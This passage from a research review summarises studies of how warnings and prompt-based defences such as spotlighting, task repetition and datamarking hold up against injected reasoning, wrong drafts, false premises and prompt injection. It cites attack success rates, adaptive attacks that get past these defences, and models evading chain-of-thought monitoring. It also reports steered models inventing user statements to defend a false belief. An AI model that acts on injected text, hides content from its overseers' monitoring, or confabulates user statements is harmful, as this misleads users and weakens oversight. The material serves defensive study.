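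In the basic version, the researchers asked the model to check the draft step by step, give a verdict and write a correct solution. In the labelled version, they repeatedly stated that the draft's final answer was incorrect, told the model not to copy it and supplied the verdict. Comparing the two shows the effect of telling the model that the answer is wrong instead of only asking it to check. The table shows accuracy on GPQA Diamond for six open-weight models from 2025, along with recovery shares calculated from those accuracies.

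| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Wrong draft with label | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-32B | 66.8% | 49.4% | 64.9% | 0.89 |
| Nemotron-7B | 51.6% | 35.3% | 50.3% | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6% | 34.2% | 54.9% | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.8% | 27.1% | 38.2% | 0.54 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58.2% | 35.7% | 44.1% | 0.37 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.0% | 16.9% | 32.1% | 0.51 |

GPQA is a multiple-choice test, so labelling a draft as wrong also rules out one of the options, and these shares may overstate how well the label counters the draft. This effect is clearer on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, where five of the six models did better with a labelled wrong draft than with no draft. Nemotron-32B scored 67.2% with no draft, 32.7% with an unlabelled wrong draft and 80.3% with a labelled one. A warning that only undid the draft's harm wouldn't raise a model above its no-draft score,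 so part of the gain probably comes from ruling out an option.

Competition mathematics gives a cleaner measure, because knowing that one answer is wrong leaves almost as many possible answers as before. Cheng and colleagues used four problem sets, from the 2024 and 2025 editions of two competitions, AIME and HMMT. Nemotron-32B's recovery share was between 0.56 and 0.78, and Qwen3-32B's was between 0.32 and 0.67. The label made little difference to gpt-oss-20b, with shares from −0.03 to 0.17, and it lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on all four sets. On AIME 2024, gpt-oss-120b scored 66.2% with no draft, 43.8% with an unlabelled draft and 25.0% with a labelled one, a recovery share of −0.83. Each set has only 10 to 21 problems, so the individual figures are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall on all four sets.

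In another version, the researchers did not ask the model to check the draft. They still told it to write a correct solution if the draft was incorrect, so it had some notice that the draft might be wrong. The table orders the versions by the strength of their wording.

| Task and model | No draft | Draft only | Asked to check | Told it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025, Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 67.6% | 65.5% | 77.1% |
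| HMMT 2025, gpt-oss-120b | 61.0% | 53.0% | 48.5% | 40.0% |
| GPQA, Nemotron-32B | 66.8% | 39.4% | 49.4% | 64.9% |
| GPQA, gpt-oss-120b | 58.2% | 38.2% | 35.7% | 44.1% |

Asking the models to check did not reliably improve accuracy. It raised Nemotron-32B's accuracy by ten points on GPQA but slightly lowered it on HMMT, and it lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on both. On HMMT, gpt-oss-120b did worse each time the wording was made stronger.

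It is not clear why the label harmed gpt-oss-120b. On AIME 2025, the model scored 70.9% in the runs where it correctly rejected an unlabelled wrong draft, compared with 34.1% when the researchers told it the draft was wrong. The runs where it rejected the draft itself are a favourable selection, because a model that can find the mistake can probably also solve the problem. But perhaps a model that is told the draft is wrong checks it less carefully, or spends its effort looking for the mistake instead of solving the problem. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

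When gpt-oss-20b correctly rejected the draft, it still scored only 28.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 51.9% when it had no draft. A warning can fail even when it supplies the correct information. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) edited models' internal activations to change the topic they treated as the user's request. A warning that named the true topic restored it in under 5% of answers.

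A rejected draft can also influence the structure of the new solution. Cheng and colleagues studied this with Game of 24, a puzzle where the player combines four integers with arithmetic to make 24. Each solution forms a tree of operations, so they compared solutions by counting the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions that models wrote after seeing a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions they wrote without one, even when the draft had a label.

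The resemblance might arise because the researchers had told the models they could reuse sound ideas from the draft, but it persisted without that permission in a test with unlabelled drafts. It also doesn't have to lower accuracy much. With the label, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on the puzzle rose from 41.6% to 74.4%, close to its normal 78.3%.

The leading closed models lost much less accuracy, so a label would have had less to restore. With one unlabelled draft, GPT-5 lost at most about 6 percentage points on any of the four competition sets, and Gemini 3 Pro at most about 4. Cheng and colleagues didn't test the label on these models.

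These drafts, like the altered thoughts in *Process or Result?*, appeared in the prompt with an introduction. Neither study tested whether explicitly stating that the reasoning is wrong helps when the prefix is already inside the thinking block. The recovery shares for labelled drafts may overstate how often models would recover in that case, because a model that has begun to continue from a false thought has more to undo than one inspecting a draft.

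### Sources declared unreliable

A developer who writes a warning seldom knows that a particular passage is wrong, and may know only that its source is unreliable. Two studies from 2026 tested statements about reliability, but they used answers without reasoning, so they are only indirect evidence about inserted reasoning.

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), researchers told two reasoning models that a source with a stated accuracy had chosen a particular option on a multiple-choice MMLU question. They varied the stated accuracy but kept the option the same. Bayes' rule gives the correct response to such a source. If there are four options and the source's errors are spread evenly over the three wrong ones, a source of accuracy r should change the log-odds of its chosen option by

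ln(3r / (1 − r))

Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that the option is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. If the source is 25% accurate, which is no better than guessing, the change in log-odds is 0 and the model should ignore the source. At 5% accuracy the change is about −1.8, and at 1% it is about −3.5, so the model should treat the option as less likely. If the source is never right, the model should rule the option out.

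Both models instead moved substantially toward the option when the stated accuracy was 25%, and even when it was 0%. They also moved toward it more at 1% than at 5%, the reverse of what Bayes' rule requires. Just mentioning an option seems to make a model more likely to choose it, even when the accompanying description should have the opposite effect.

A source's stated accuracy affects some models more than others. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attributed wrong answers to sources with a stated accuracy of 20%, 50% or 90%. Gemma and Claude responded more strongly to the stated accuracy, especially at 90%. GPT's behaviour was fairly stable across the three levels, and Qwen adopted the wrong answers at similar rates at all three.

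In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its correct answer when a source described as 20% accurate disagreed with it, but changed its answer to match a source described as 90% accurate. Qwen3-32B correctly answered a numerical-methods question under a neutral prompt, but switched to a wrong option when the researchers attributed that option to a student's guess or to a source, regardless of the source's stated accuracy. If a model generally behaves as Qwen3-32B did here, telling it that a text comes from an unreliable source may do little to reduce the text's influence.

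## Warnings against injected text in documents and tool results

Developers seldom know which sentence in a web page is false or hostile, but they know that the page came from outside, so they can warn the model about everything in a document or tool result. The usual methods are to tell the model to ignore instructions in that text, to repeat the user's task after it, and to mark where it begins and ends. Each method changes only the prompt, so developers can also use it with closed models. Developers can put marks around forged reasoning in a web page, but not around an inserted reasoning prefix, because the prefix is inside the thinking block.

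### Telling the model to ignore the text

An early test of such an instruction used distracting text rather than an attack. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added an irrelevant sentence to each of 100 problems based on GSM8K. For example, a question about fairground tickets might also mention a neighbour's trip to the bus station. The researchers told the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information", but it still had to work out which sentence was irrelevant.

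OpenAI's code-davinci-002, reasoning step by step, solved 95% of the original problems. Adding the extra sentence lowered accuracy to 72.4%, and adding the instruction raised it to 77.8%, a recovery share of about 0.24. The share for text-davinci-003, another OpenAI model, was about 0.25. A stricter measure counted a problem as solved only if the model solved it with each irrelevant sentence the researchers tried. By that measure, code-davinci-002 solved 6% of the problems without the instruction and 15% with it.

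Showing the model one worked example that contained an irrelevant sentence helped about as much as the instruction (76.8%). Taking the majority answer from 20 attempts helped much more (88.1%) but took much more compute. Accuracy was lower when the irrelevant sentence was on the same topic as the problem (63.1%) than when it was off-topic (80.7%).

Developers usually warn a model about prompt injection by telling it not to obey anything in the document. The warning relies on the model to recognize a command in the text and give the developer's instruction more weight. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested this on 1,000 documents, each with a hidden command to reply with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if the keyword replaced the proper answer. The warning barely changed the success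 rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was about 60%. It lowered the rate more for text-davinci-003, but many attacks still succeeded.

Adding examples of how to handle an injection lowered the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 5%. Hines and colleagues were wary of this result because their examples and their test attacks reflected the same knowledge of how attackers work.

Reasoning models have more opportunity to apply an instruction to ignore injected text before they answer. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models for prompt injection on the SEP benchmark, which hides low-priority instructions in the data. Their prompt told the models not to follow other instructions in the data. They varied the length of the thinking from 100 to 16,000 tokens by cutting it off or prompting the model to continue. QwQ-32B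 ignored about 35% of the hidden instructions with the shortest thinking and about 75% with the longest.

Wu and colleagues attribute this improvement mainly to the instruction, arguing that longer thinking gives the model more chance to recognise and apply it. But they varied the length of the thinking, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction. The result also seems to conflict with *The Curse of Helpfulness*, where turning thinking on made models of up to about 32 billion parameters worse at ignoring stray instructions, possibly because Wu and colleagues compared long thinking with thinking cut off after 100 tokens, which may be worse than no thinking at all.

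Longer thinking also brought more of the injected material into the reasoning. For R1-Qwen-14B, the share of thinking blocks without any of it fell from about 90% to below 20%. This doesn't mean that the model obeyed, since a model may mention a hidden command only to reject it. These mentions are more worrying when a model can call tools while thinking, because it may act on the command before it answers.

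### Repeating the task

Another method, called prompt sandwiching, repeats the trusted task after the untrusted text. *RAISED* (2026) describes a version for agents in which the software repeats the task after every tool response, so the prompt grows by one copy of the task each time. Some versions combine this with other defences. For example, the spam-detection prompt in *Reasoning Hijacking* (2026) encloses the email in dashes and then repeats that the task is to identify spam.

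The method assumes that an injection works by distracting the model from its task. Like the corrective cue that Yang and colleagues tested, the reminder comes just before the model continues, where it may have more influence than a warning much earlier in the prompt.

However, a model can follow an injection and still complete the user's task. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents that complete tasks by typing computer commands. Attacks succeeded against GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs, yet it completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs. It often treated the injected instructions as a legitimate part of the task. Reminding such a model of its task gives it little reason to reject injected instructions that look like part of it.

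A reminder is also less useful when the task is vague. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates attacks automatically, includes banking tasks that leave the agent different amounts of freedom. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time on the most open tasks and 13.9% on the fully specified ones. Attack success also tended to rise with the agent's freedom with prompt-based defences in place.

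In tests for *ROPE* (2026), attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash still succeeded 48.6% of the time with sandwiching, which repeats the task. Sandwiching may therefore help somewhat, but it is far from enough to make an agent safe with hostile documents.

### Marking untrusted text

Hines and colleagues coined the term spotlighting for a family of methods that make the origin of outside text more obvious. With each method, the developer marks or transforms the text and tells the model how to recognise it and not to obey it. The table shows how often attacks succeeded when GPT-3.5 Turbo was asked to summarise a document.

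| Method | What the model sees | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No marking | The ordinary document | About 60% |
| Delimiting | A symbol before and after the document | About half as often |
| Datamarking | A symbol in place of every space | 3.1% |
| Encoding | The whole document in a code such as base64 | 0.0% |

Datamarking caused no measurable harm on four language benchmarks. Encoding requires the model to decode the text, which GPT-4 did well but GPT-3.5 Turbo often got wrong. The attacks were very simple, since they all asked for a single keyword.

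Hines and colleagues advised against delimiters because an attacker who knows the symbols can imitate them. They suggested choosing new marks at random for each request. If a mark has k characters drawn from a set of N, the attacker's chance of guessing it is 1/Nᵏ. With five characters from a set of 30, that is about one in 24 million.

Random marks prevent an attacker from faking the end of the document, but they don't help the model judge what is inside. *PARSE* (2026) points out that marking doesn't help distinguish injected text that imitates the rest of the document. Style may also influence the model more than the marks do, as it mostly outweighed role tags in the open models that Ye and colleagues probed.

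It is unclear how much datamarking teaches the model about where text came from. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserts a marker every eight characters in incoming emails. Tests showed that it works mainly by breaking up the tokens of injected commands, so the model is less likely to read them as commands. The quality of the model's summaries stayed mostly the same.

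This would help explain why delimiters, which leave the words intact, worked so much worse than datamarking in 2024. It also suggests a limit to how well datamarking can protect against inserted reasoning and other false claims, since a model that can still read a document well enough to summarise it can presumably still take in a false statement from it.

### Results on newer models

Nguyen and colleagues compared several defences on a difficult part of their benchmark, with 20 attacks and up to 10 tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. They tested five models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The recovery shares below use resistance in place of accuracy and assume 100% resistance when there is no attack.

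| Defence | Average attack success | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | – |
| Instructions against injection | 14.3% | 0.75 |
| Delimiters around outside text | 25.7% | 0.56 |
| Paraphrasing outside text | 41.9% | 0.28 |
| A separate guard model | 43.8% to 44.0% | About 0.25 |

Instructions worked best here, although they had done almost nothing for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Newer models may follow a developer's instructions better, but the tests also used different attacks and prompts. The table may slightly overstate how well the defences worked, because the researchers chose tasks where undefended agents had done badly, and the attacks' success rate might have fallen somewhat on a second run even without a defence. For four of the five models, the prompt-based defences covered only seven of the ten tasks.

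The instructions raised completion of the user's tasks under attack by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.6 points for GPT-4o-mini, but lowered it by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B. With delimiters, GPT-4o-mini completed slightly fewer tasks (down 3.6 points) and Gemma 3 12B far fewer (down 18.3 points).

Other results are less favourable. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) tested instructions, delimiters and task repetition on Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The defences reduced attack success inconsistently and sometimes did no better than no defence.

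The wording of a warning also matters a lot. *CARI* (2026) compares two prompts for coding agents that read hostile text in tool outputs and error messages. One is a general warning that such text might contain misleading or unsafe instructions, with an instruction to reject harmful requests. The other is a stricter policy that prohibits specific kinds of action, such as reading secrets, sending data out or tampering with tests. *CARI* also tests the agents on harmless versions of the tasks.

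| Model and prompt | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, general warning | 94.7% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, specific policy | 6.0% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, general warning | 66.0% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, specific policy | 11.3% | 20.7% |

With the general warning, the agent has to decide which requests are harmful. The policy requires much less judgment, because the agent can refuse an action without working out who asked for it. But the policy probably also ruled out actions that the harmless tasks needed, and a coding agent that fails four out of five ordinary tasks has little practical use.

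### Attackers who adapt

Tests with a fixed set of attacks can make a defence look much stronger than it is, because real attackers can change their approach when an attempt fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who refined their attempts for each one. For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero.

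Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents work with tools such as email and banking. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search for better attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. In a competition with over 500 participants, people found 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching. These counts don't show which defence is stronger, since they depend on how often people attacked each one.

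Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with these defences and those that worked without them. This is strong evidence that the defences blocked particular attacks without fixing the underlying weakness.

The researchers deliberately gave the attackers plenty of computing power and repeated attempts. Someone who plants text on a web page and waits for an unknown agent to read it has fewer opportunities to learn, though they could practise on a similar agent first. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) says adaptive tests of web agent defences are still limited in scope. It also cites another study in which adaptive attacks bypassed all eight defences tested.

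Newer models may be harder to attack even when the attacker adapts. In *AutoDojo*, fixed attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-v4-Pro less than 10% of the time with no defence. A filter that screened incoming text lowered this to zero, but reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. With the filter in place, adaptive attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time. This is far below the 95% in the 2025 tests, but the gap can't be attributed to the model alone because the defence and the attacks also differed.

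### Instructions to correct misinformation

A false statement needn't contain a command, so an instruction to ignore commands may not cover it. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a more suitable instruction, which was to correct any misinformation. They gave eight language models 400 mathematics questions with plausible but wrong equations in the user's message. In one condition, the system prompt contained this instruction and showed the model how to follow it.

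They scored each model only on questions it had answered correctly without the false equations. The models were from 2023 and 2024, and none was a reasoning model in the sense used here. The recovery shares are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | No false equations | False equations | Told to correct them | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.0% | 85.6% | 88.2% | 0.21 |
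| Llama 3.2 90B | 96.4% | 56.7% | 69.1% | 0.31 |
| Qwen2 72B | 95.2% | 73.5% | 74.9% | 0.07 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 88.2% | 55.8% | 55.0% | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 88.4% | 38.3% | 44.1% | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.3% | 38.4% | 38.7% | 0.01 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 76.9% | 26.4% | 21.4% | −0.10 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 40.7% | 26.8% | −0.45 |

Even with the instruction, the models properly corrected the misinformation in only 48.25% of cases. They made no attempt in 17%, and in the remaining 34.75% they left errors in place or introduced new ones. They had solved the same questions before, so they had the necessary knowledge.

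Attempting a correction can also do harm. With the instruction, Llama 3.2 1B attempted corrections in 51.5% of cases, up from 2.25%, but nearly all of its corrections were wrong, which explains why its accuracy fell so sharply.

For GPT-4o-mini, the instruction raised accuracy by 2.6 points when the question came with false equations but lowered it by 1.9 points when there were none. At those rates, the instruction would raise average accuracy only if more than about 43% of questions came with false equations. Both differences are small, so this threshold is very rough, but false equations would have to be common for the instruction to help overall.

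In *Output Discipline Sets the Floor*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) replaced the general instruction with a compulsory check. Before the model solved the problem, it had to test the numbers and relations in each supplied equation, and the procedure rewrote any equation that failed. The check caught 89.8% of false premises and wrongly flagged 6.8% of true ones. Accuracy returned to what it had been without misinformation. But the researchers tested only one model, and the misinformation had lowered its accuracy by just 3.9 points, so there was little to recover.

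### When the model overcorrects

Detecting injected text doesn't guarantee a good answer either. Paeng (2026), in *The Injection Paradox*, gave models 40 Korean documents about wireless earbuds and asked them to recommend two products. Four of the documents were about a product from Edifier, a lesser-known brand. Paeng hid in one of those four an instruction to recommend the Edifier product and left the other three unchanged.

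The instruction had opposite effects on different models. GPT-4o-mini recommended the Edifier product 17% of the time without the instruction and 40% with it. The rate fell from 54% to 8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 26% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it hardly changed for Claude Haiku 4.5. The two larger Claude models resisted the attack, but they recommended the product much less often than they would have with untampered documents.

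Ignoring an attack and behaving as if it were absent are therefore different goals. To meet the first, a model only has to avoid doing what the injected text asks. The second requires that the injected text leave the probability of every answer unchanged:

P(answer | documents with injection) = P(answer | documents without injection)

Opus would get an excellent score on a test that counted only successful attacks. But a company could exploit this kind of overcorrection by planting an obvious injection in a competitor's documents.

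Some of the fall could come from reasonable caution, since a model that discards the altered document has less evidence in the product's favour. To test this, Paeng replaced that document with one about another brand. Opus then recommended the Edifier product 28% of the time, compared with 8% when the hidden instruction was present. The instruction had apparently led Opus to discount the product's other documents too. Sonnet's rate was 8% in both cases, so discarding the one document could account for its entire fall.

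Paeng then tried several additions to the prompt, with 50 trials for each. The table shows how often the models recommended the Edifier product.

| Condition | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No injection | 54% | 26% |
| Injection, no defence | 8% | 8% |
| General warning about manipulation | 12% | 2% |
| Warning about prompt injection | 20% | 6% |
| Injection warning and product criteria | 34% | 6% |
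| Product criteria alone | 36% | 22% |
| Example of how to treat an injected document | 0% | 2% |
| Free reasoning before the recommendation | 6% | 0% |
| Forced check of every document for injections | 4% | 0% |

None of the additions restored the original rate in either model. The best one contained no warning and told the model to judge products by features such as battery life, noise cancellation and price. Its recovery share was about 0.61 for Opus and 0.78 for Sonnet, though the Sonnet figure is rough because that model had lost only 18 points. The criteria might also favour the Edifier product without any injection, since its specifications are competitive, in which case part of the gain isn't recovery from the attack.

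With the forced check, both models found the injection in every trial. In 96% of trials, they also said they would ignore the instruction and treat the product fairly. Yet Opus recommended the product only 4% of the time, and Sonnet never did. Without an injection, Opus recommended it in 54% of ordinary trials and in 72% of trials where it reasoned first, although that reasoning prompt didn't include a check for injections.

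The effect may not be equally strong in other settings. In a version that also lengthened the altered document and added promotional language, Opus's recommendations of an Apple product fell from 76% to 42%. Its recommendations of a Samsung product fell from 34% to 20%, but with 50 trials that drop could be chance. Sonnet's recommendations of the Samsung product rose from 28% to 40%. All the trials concerned earbuds and used Korean text, so they don't show how often models overcorrect in other tasks.

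## Why a model can read a warning and still follow the inserted text

An instruction influenced Claude Opus 4.6 even though the model had written that it would ignore it. Several explanations could account for failures like this, and more than one may be true, but they predict different things about which warnings should work.

### Weaker control inside the reasoning

A warning in the user's message is partly an instruction about how to think, and reasoning models follow such instructions poorly. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open-weight models from 2025 on 300 questions, each with a rule that software could check. The rules were to use a particular language, stay under a word limit, end with a fixed disclaimer, write in JSON, use only capital letters or avoid commas. In one version the rule applied to the thinking block, and in the other to reasoning written out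 in the answer.

On average, the models followed the rule 15.6% of the time in their thinking and 57.3% of the time in their answers. Qwen3-235B had the highest score in its answers, 78.7%, but scored only 25.0% in its thinking. No model ever kept to JSON or capital letters while thinking. DeepSeek-R1 followed the language rule every time. The lowest scores on that rule, about 27%, are little evidence that a model was following it, because English was the required language in 14 of the 52 cases and a model that always thought in English would have scored the same.

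The models also followed rules less often on harder sets of questions, even after the researchers adjusted for reasoning length. Warnings may therefore be least effective on hard problems, where Jia and Mu found that errors carry through most often.

When the researchers told a model that its reasoning had broken the rule and let it try again, compliance rose by an average of 16.6 points but stayed below 45% for every model. Some of the gain came from shorter reasoning on the second attempt, which made the word limit easier to meet. Training gpt-oss-20b on 238 examples of compliant reasoning raised its compliance from 11% to 27%, while its accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. The weakness therefore seems to come at least partly from training that focuses little on how a model reasons.

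*The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) traces part of the problem to the first word of the model's thinking. Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B start their thinking with "Okay" more than 99% of the time. Instructions like "write in capital letters" made a compliant first token more likely, but its probability stayed below 0.25%. Blocking the usual opening words raised the average compliance score from 0.08 to 0.25 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.03 to 0.23 for OLMo.

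A warning might similarly make an objection such as "wait" more likely after the inserted text, but still leave it too unlikely to appear. Researchers could test this by comparing the probability of such words with and without the warning. An inserted prefix also occupies the start of the reasoning, where the model would otherwise have its first chance to act on the warning.

Supplying a compliant opening helped much less when the instruction was to leave out a particular word. Among 12 models, those that were good at adding things or changing style tended to be slightly worse at leaving things out. Disregarding an inserted thought is probably more like leaving something out, so a model that can reason in Spanish on request won't necessarily be able to disregard an inserted thought.

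Newer models generally have more control. GLM-5.2 had an average compliance score of 0.50 without special help. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a broader decline in how easily models can be monitored. According to a news report on the same tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), recent models are better at omitting specified content from their reasoning but still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) identifies reinforcement learning and model-generated training data as possible causes of greater control.

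If weak control is the main reason warnings fail, the same warning should work better in these newer models, and when it applies to the answer instead of the thinking. But a warning about a false value differs from a rule about commas because ignoring the warning often makes the answer wrong, and reinforcement learning rewards correct answers. Some models can also act on a warning while they reason. Nemotron-32B recovered most of its lost accuracy on GPQA when Cheng and colleagues told it that a draft was wrong.

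Reasoning may also weaken the effect of instructions about the answer. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models and found that reasoning step by step could make them worse at following instructions. When the models reasoned first, their attention, which determines how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, was less focused on the instructions. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar tension between reasoning ability and following instructions in mathematics. A warning at the start of a long prompt might therefore lose influence as the reasoning gets longer. If so, repeating it later should help.

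### Not knowing which part is wrong

A model may treat a warning as correct but still be unable to find the error. If so, a warning that identifies the faulty line should help much more than a general one, which should have little effect. This explanation fits the weak effect of general instructions and the low rates at which open models detect subtle edits.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) offers a possible reason. Ordinary language models seldom took back wrong answers, even when they had the knowledge to recognise the mistake. Probes for signs of truth in a model's hidden state couldn't separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones. The model apparently represented its own wrong answers as true, so it would find few errors if asked to look for them. The study left out reasoning models, which take back statements much more often.

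Even a model that correctly identifies which statement to reject has to work out what else depends on it. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) tested this by withdrawing evidence for a conclusion. In one example, a model chooses candidate B because B has priority, and is then told that the priority no longer applies. B is still the right choice because it also has the higher score, 95 against 80. Models often dropped the correct answer along with the withdrawn reason. A warning about one bad step could similarly lead a model to reject sound conclusions that have other support.

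But not every failure happens because the error is hard to find. The larger R1-Distill models recognised irrelevant thoughts almost perfectly when asked, yet often continued from them. When Cheng and colleagues told gpt-oss-120b outright that a draft's answer was wrong, its accuracy on competition mathematics fell further.

### False text that stays in the context

A warning doesn't delete anything. Let x be the question, w the warning and z the inserted prefix. The model then draws each new reasoning token from

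rᵢ ~ P( · | x, w, z, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

Without the warning, the formula is the same except that w is missing. Either way, z can affect every later token, directly or through the reasoning that builds on it. The warning would cancel the prefix completely only if z made no difference to any of these probabilities. The way the model generates text doesn't guarantee this, so the model would have to learn to ignore z at every step.

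If this account is right, some influence should remain even after a model explicitly rejects the inserted text. Cheng and colleagues found this with wrong drafts, whose structure still showed up in later solutions. A late warning should also help less than an early one, because more of the reasoning already rests on the false text, and deleting the text before the model continues should work better than any warning.

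Correct text in the context doesn't automatically cancel false text. Garcia tested models on correct steps followed by a wrong answer line and found that Mistral-7B gave the wrong answer 98% of the time and Qwen3-14B 48%. The steps were right next to the wrong answer and contradicted it as directly as any warning could.

This explanation does little to predict how large the effect should be. Like the inserted text, the warning stays in the context and affects every later token, so something else must determine which has more influence. The effect of labels on wrong drafts ranged from recovering nearly all of the lost accuracy to lowering accuracy further, even though the draft always stayed in the context.

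### Text in the model's own voice

How much a piece of text influences the model may depend on who appears to have written it. An inserted prefix looks like the model's own thinking, while a warning in the prompt comes from someone else. If so, the same warning should work better when it is written in the first person inside the thinking block, and the inserted text should do less harm when the prompt attributes it to another writer.

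The corrective cue that Yang and colleagues tested fits the first prediction, but it differed from their instruction in more than voice.

*Self-Correction Bench* provides more direct evidence on attribution. Models produced many more words that signal a correction, such as "wait", when an error came from outside than when it was in their own output. The difference was 179.5% on a set of grade-school problems and 73.6% on a harder set. Adding "wait" to the model's own output also prompted corrections, while "but" and "however" were less effective. This suggests that the models could correct themselves but rarely started to. Their training data may have contained few examples of speakers correcting their own mistakes.

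*Cross-Context Review* (2026) builds on this result by proposing that the model review its work in a new session, so that it sees the text as someone else's. The proposal assumes that changing sessions removes the blind spot, but the researchers didn't measure this directly. They also point out that the evidence for the blind spot comes from models without reasoning training. Reasoning models often write "wait" unprompted, so their blind spot may be smaller.

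Internal evidence counts against a simple version of this explanation, in which the model mistakes inserted text for its own. Chat models are less certain after text they didn't write, and the effect can last. When Asvin G. and Lindsey started Llama-3.1-70B's answer with a topic other than the one it had planned, its uncertainty stayed higher on average over roughly the next 300 tokens. The model therefore registers at some level that the text is unusual, even as it continues from it.

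The effect also depends on training and role tags. In OLMo-3-32B, it first appeared after training on example answers, and only for text in the assistant's turn. Later preference training extended it to text outside that turn, and reinforcement learning strengthened it. None of these experiments tested whether greater uncertainty makes a model more likely to heed a warning.

Inside the thinking block, exactly who wrote the text seems to matter little. Li and Goyal found that reasoning from other models derailed a model about as much as its own reasoning did. If voice matters there, the cause is more likely the text's position and first-person form than its resemblance to the model's own style.

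### Reconciling the warning with the inserted text

A model can also accept both the warning and the inserted text and try to explain how they fit together. The clearest examples come from Ou, who changed the model's internal activations but not its text.

Ou asked reasoning models for a haiku about one topic, such as a cellphone. While each model read the request, Ou added a pattern of activations recorded from the same model as it prepared to write about another topic, such as a quark. The second topic did not appear in the prompt, and Ou made no further changes once the model began to write.

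The test used eight topics and six open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. When Ou required the models to repeat their request word for word, they gave the false topic in 47 of 48 model-topic pairs. Ou scored the poems of only four models, the three sizes of R1-Qwen and R1-Llama-8B, because the other two nearly always ran out of space before finishing a clean haiku. Claude Opus judged the topic of each poem, and a human checked its labels.

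Ou then added one of three warnings to the prompt. The table shows the results for 96 poems per condition.

| Warning | False topic only | Both topics | True topic only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Names the true topic | 92% | 5% | 3% | 0% |
| Tells the model to reread the request | 77% | 13% | 4% | 6% |
| Says that something is off | 80% | 10% | 4% | 5% |

The false topic appeared in 99% of poems without a warning and in 90% to 97% with one. Models fully recovered only 3% to 4% of the time, and a warning that named the true topic worked no better than a vague remark that something was off. Repeated poems from the same model and topic were almost always alike, so the 96 poems are closer to 32 independent results. That is too few to detect small differences between the warnings, but enough to show that none of them worked well.

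The warnings did change the reasoning. In one case, R1-Qwen-7B had to write about a quark, and the false topic was an antibiotic. The warning named the quark as the topic. The model wrote in its reasoning that the user had first asked for a quark but "then corrected themselves and said antibiotics". The user had never mentioned antibiotics, but the model followed this invented correction and wrote a haiku about an antibiotic.

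R1-Qwen-7B invented stories about the user in 8% of cases after the vague warning, 33% after the instruction to reread and 46% after the warning that named the topic. Ou interprets this as the model defending a false belief harder as the contrary evidence becomes clearer. But the stories appeared in only 29% of all warned cases. In the rest, the model asserted the false topic without inventing a story. Recovery was also as rare after the vague warning, which produced the fewest stories, as after the other two. The stories may therefore be a by-product of the failure rather than its cause.

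The edited models still attended to the true topic, but it no longer determined their answers. In R1-Qwen-7B, the edit made attention to that topic two to three times stronger than normal. When Ou blocked this attention in R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Qwen-14B, every poem was still about the false topic. Blocking it in unedited models made them lose the requested topic every time.

A test on a simple sentence-completion task gave a similar result. The parts of the model that normally find and copy a name still attended to the correct name but passed on the false one, so inspecting only the model's attention would not reveal the error.

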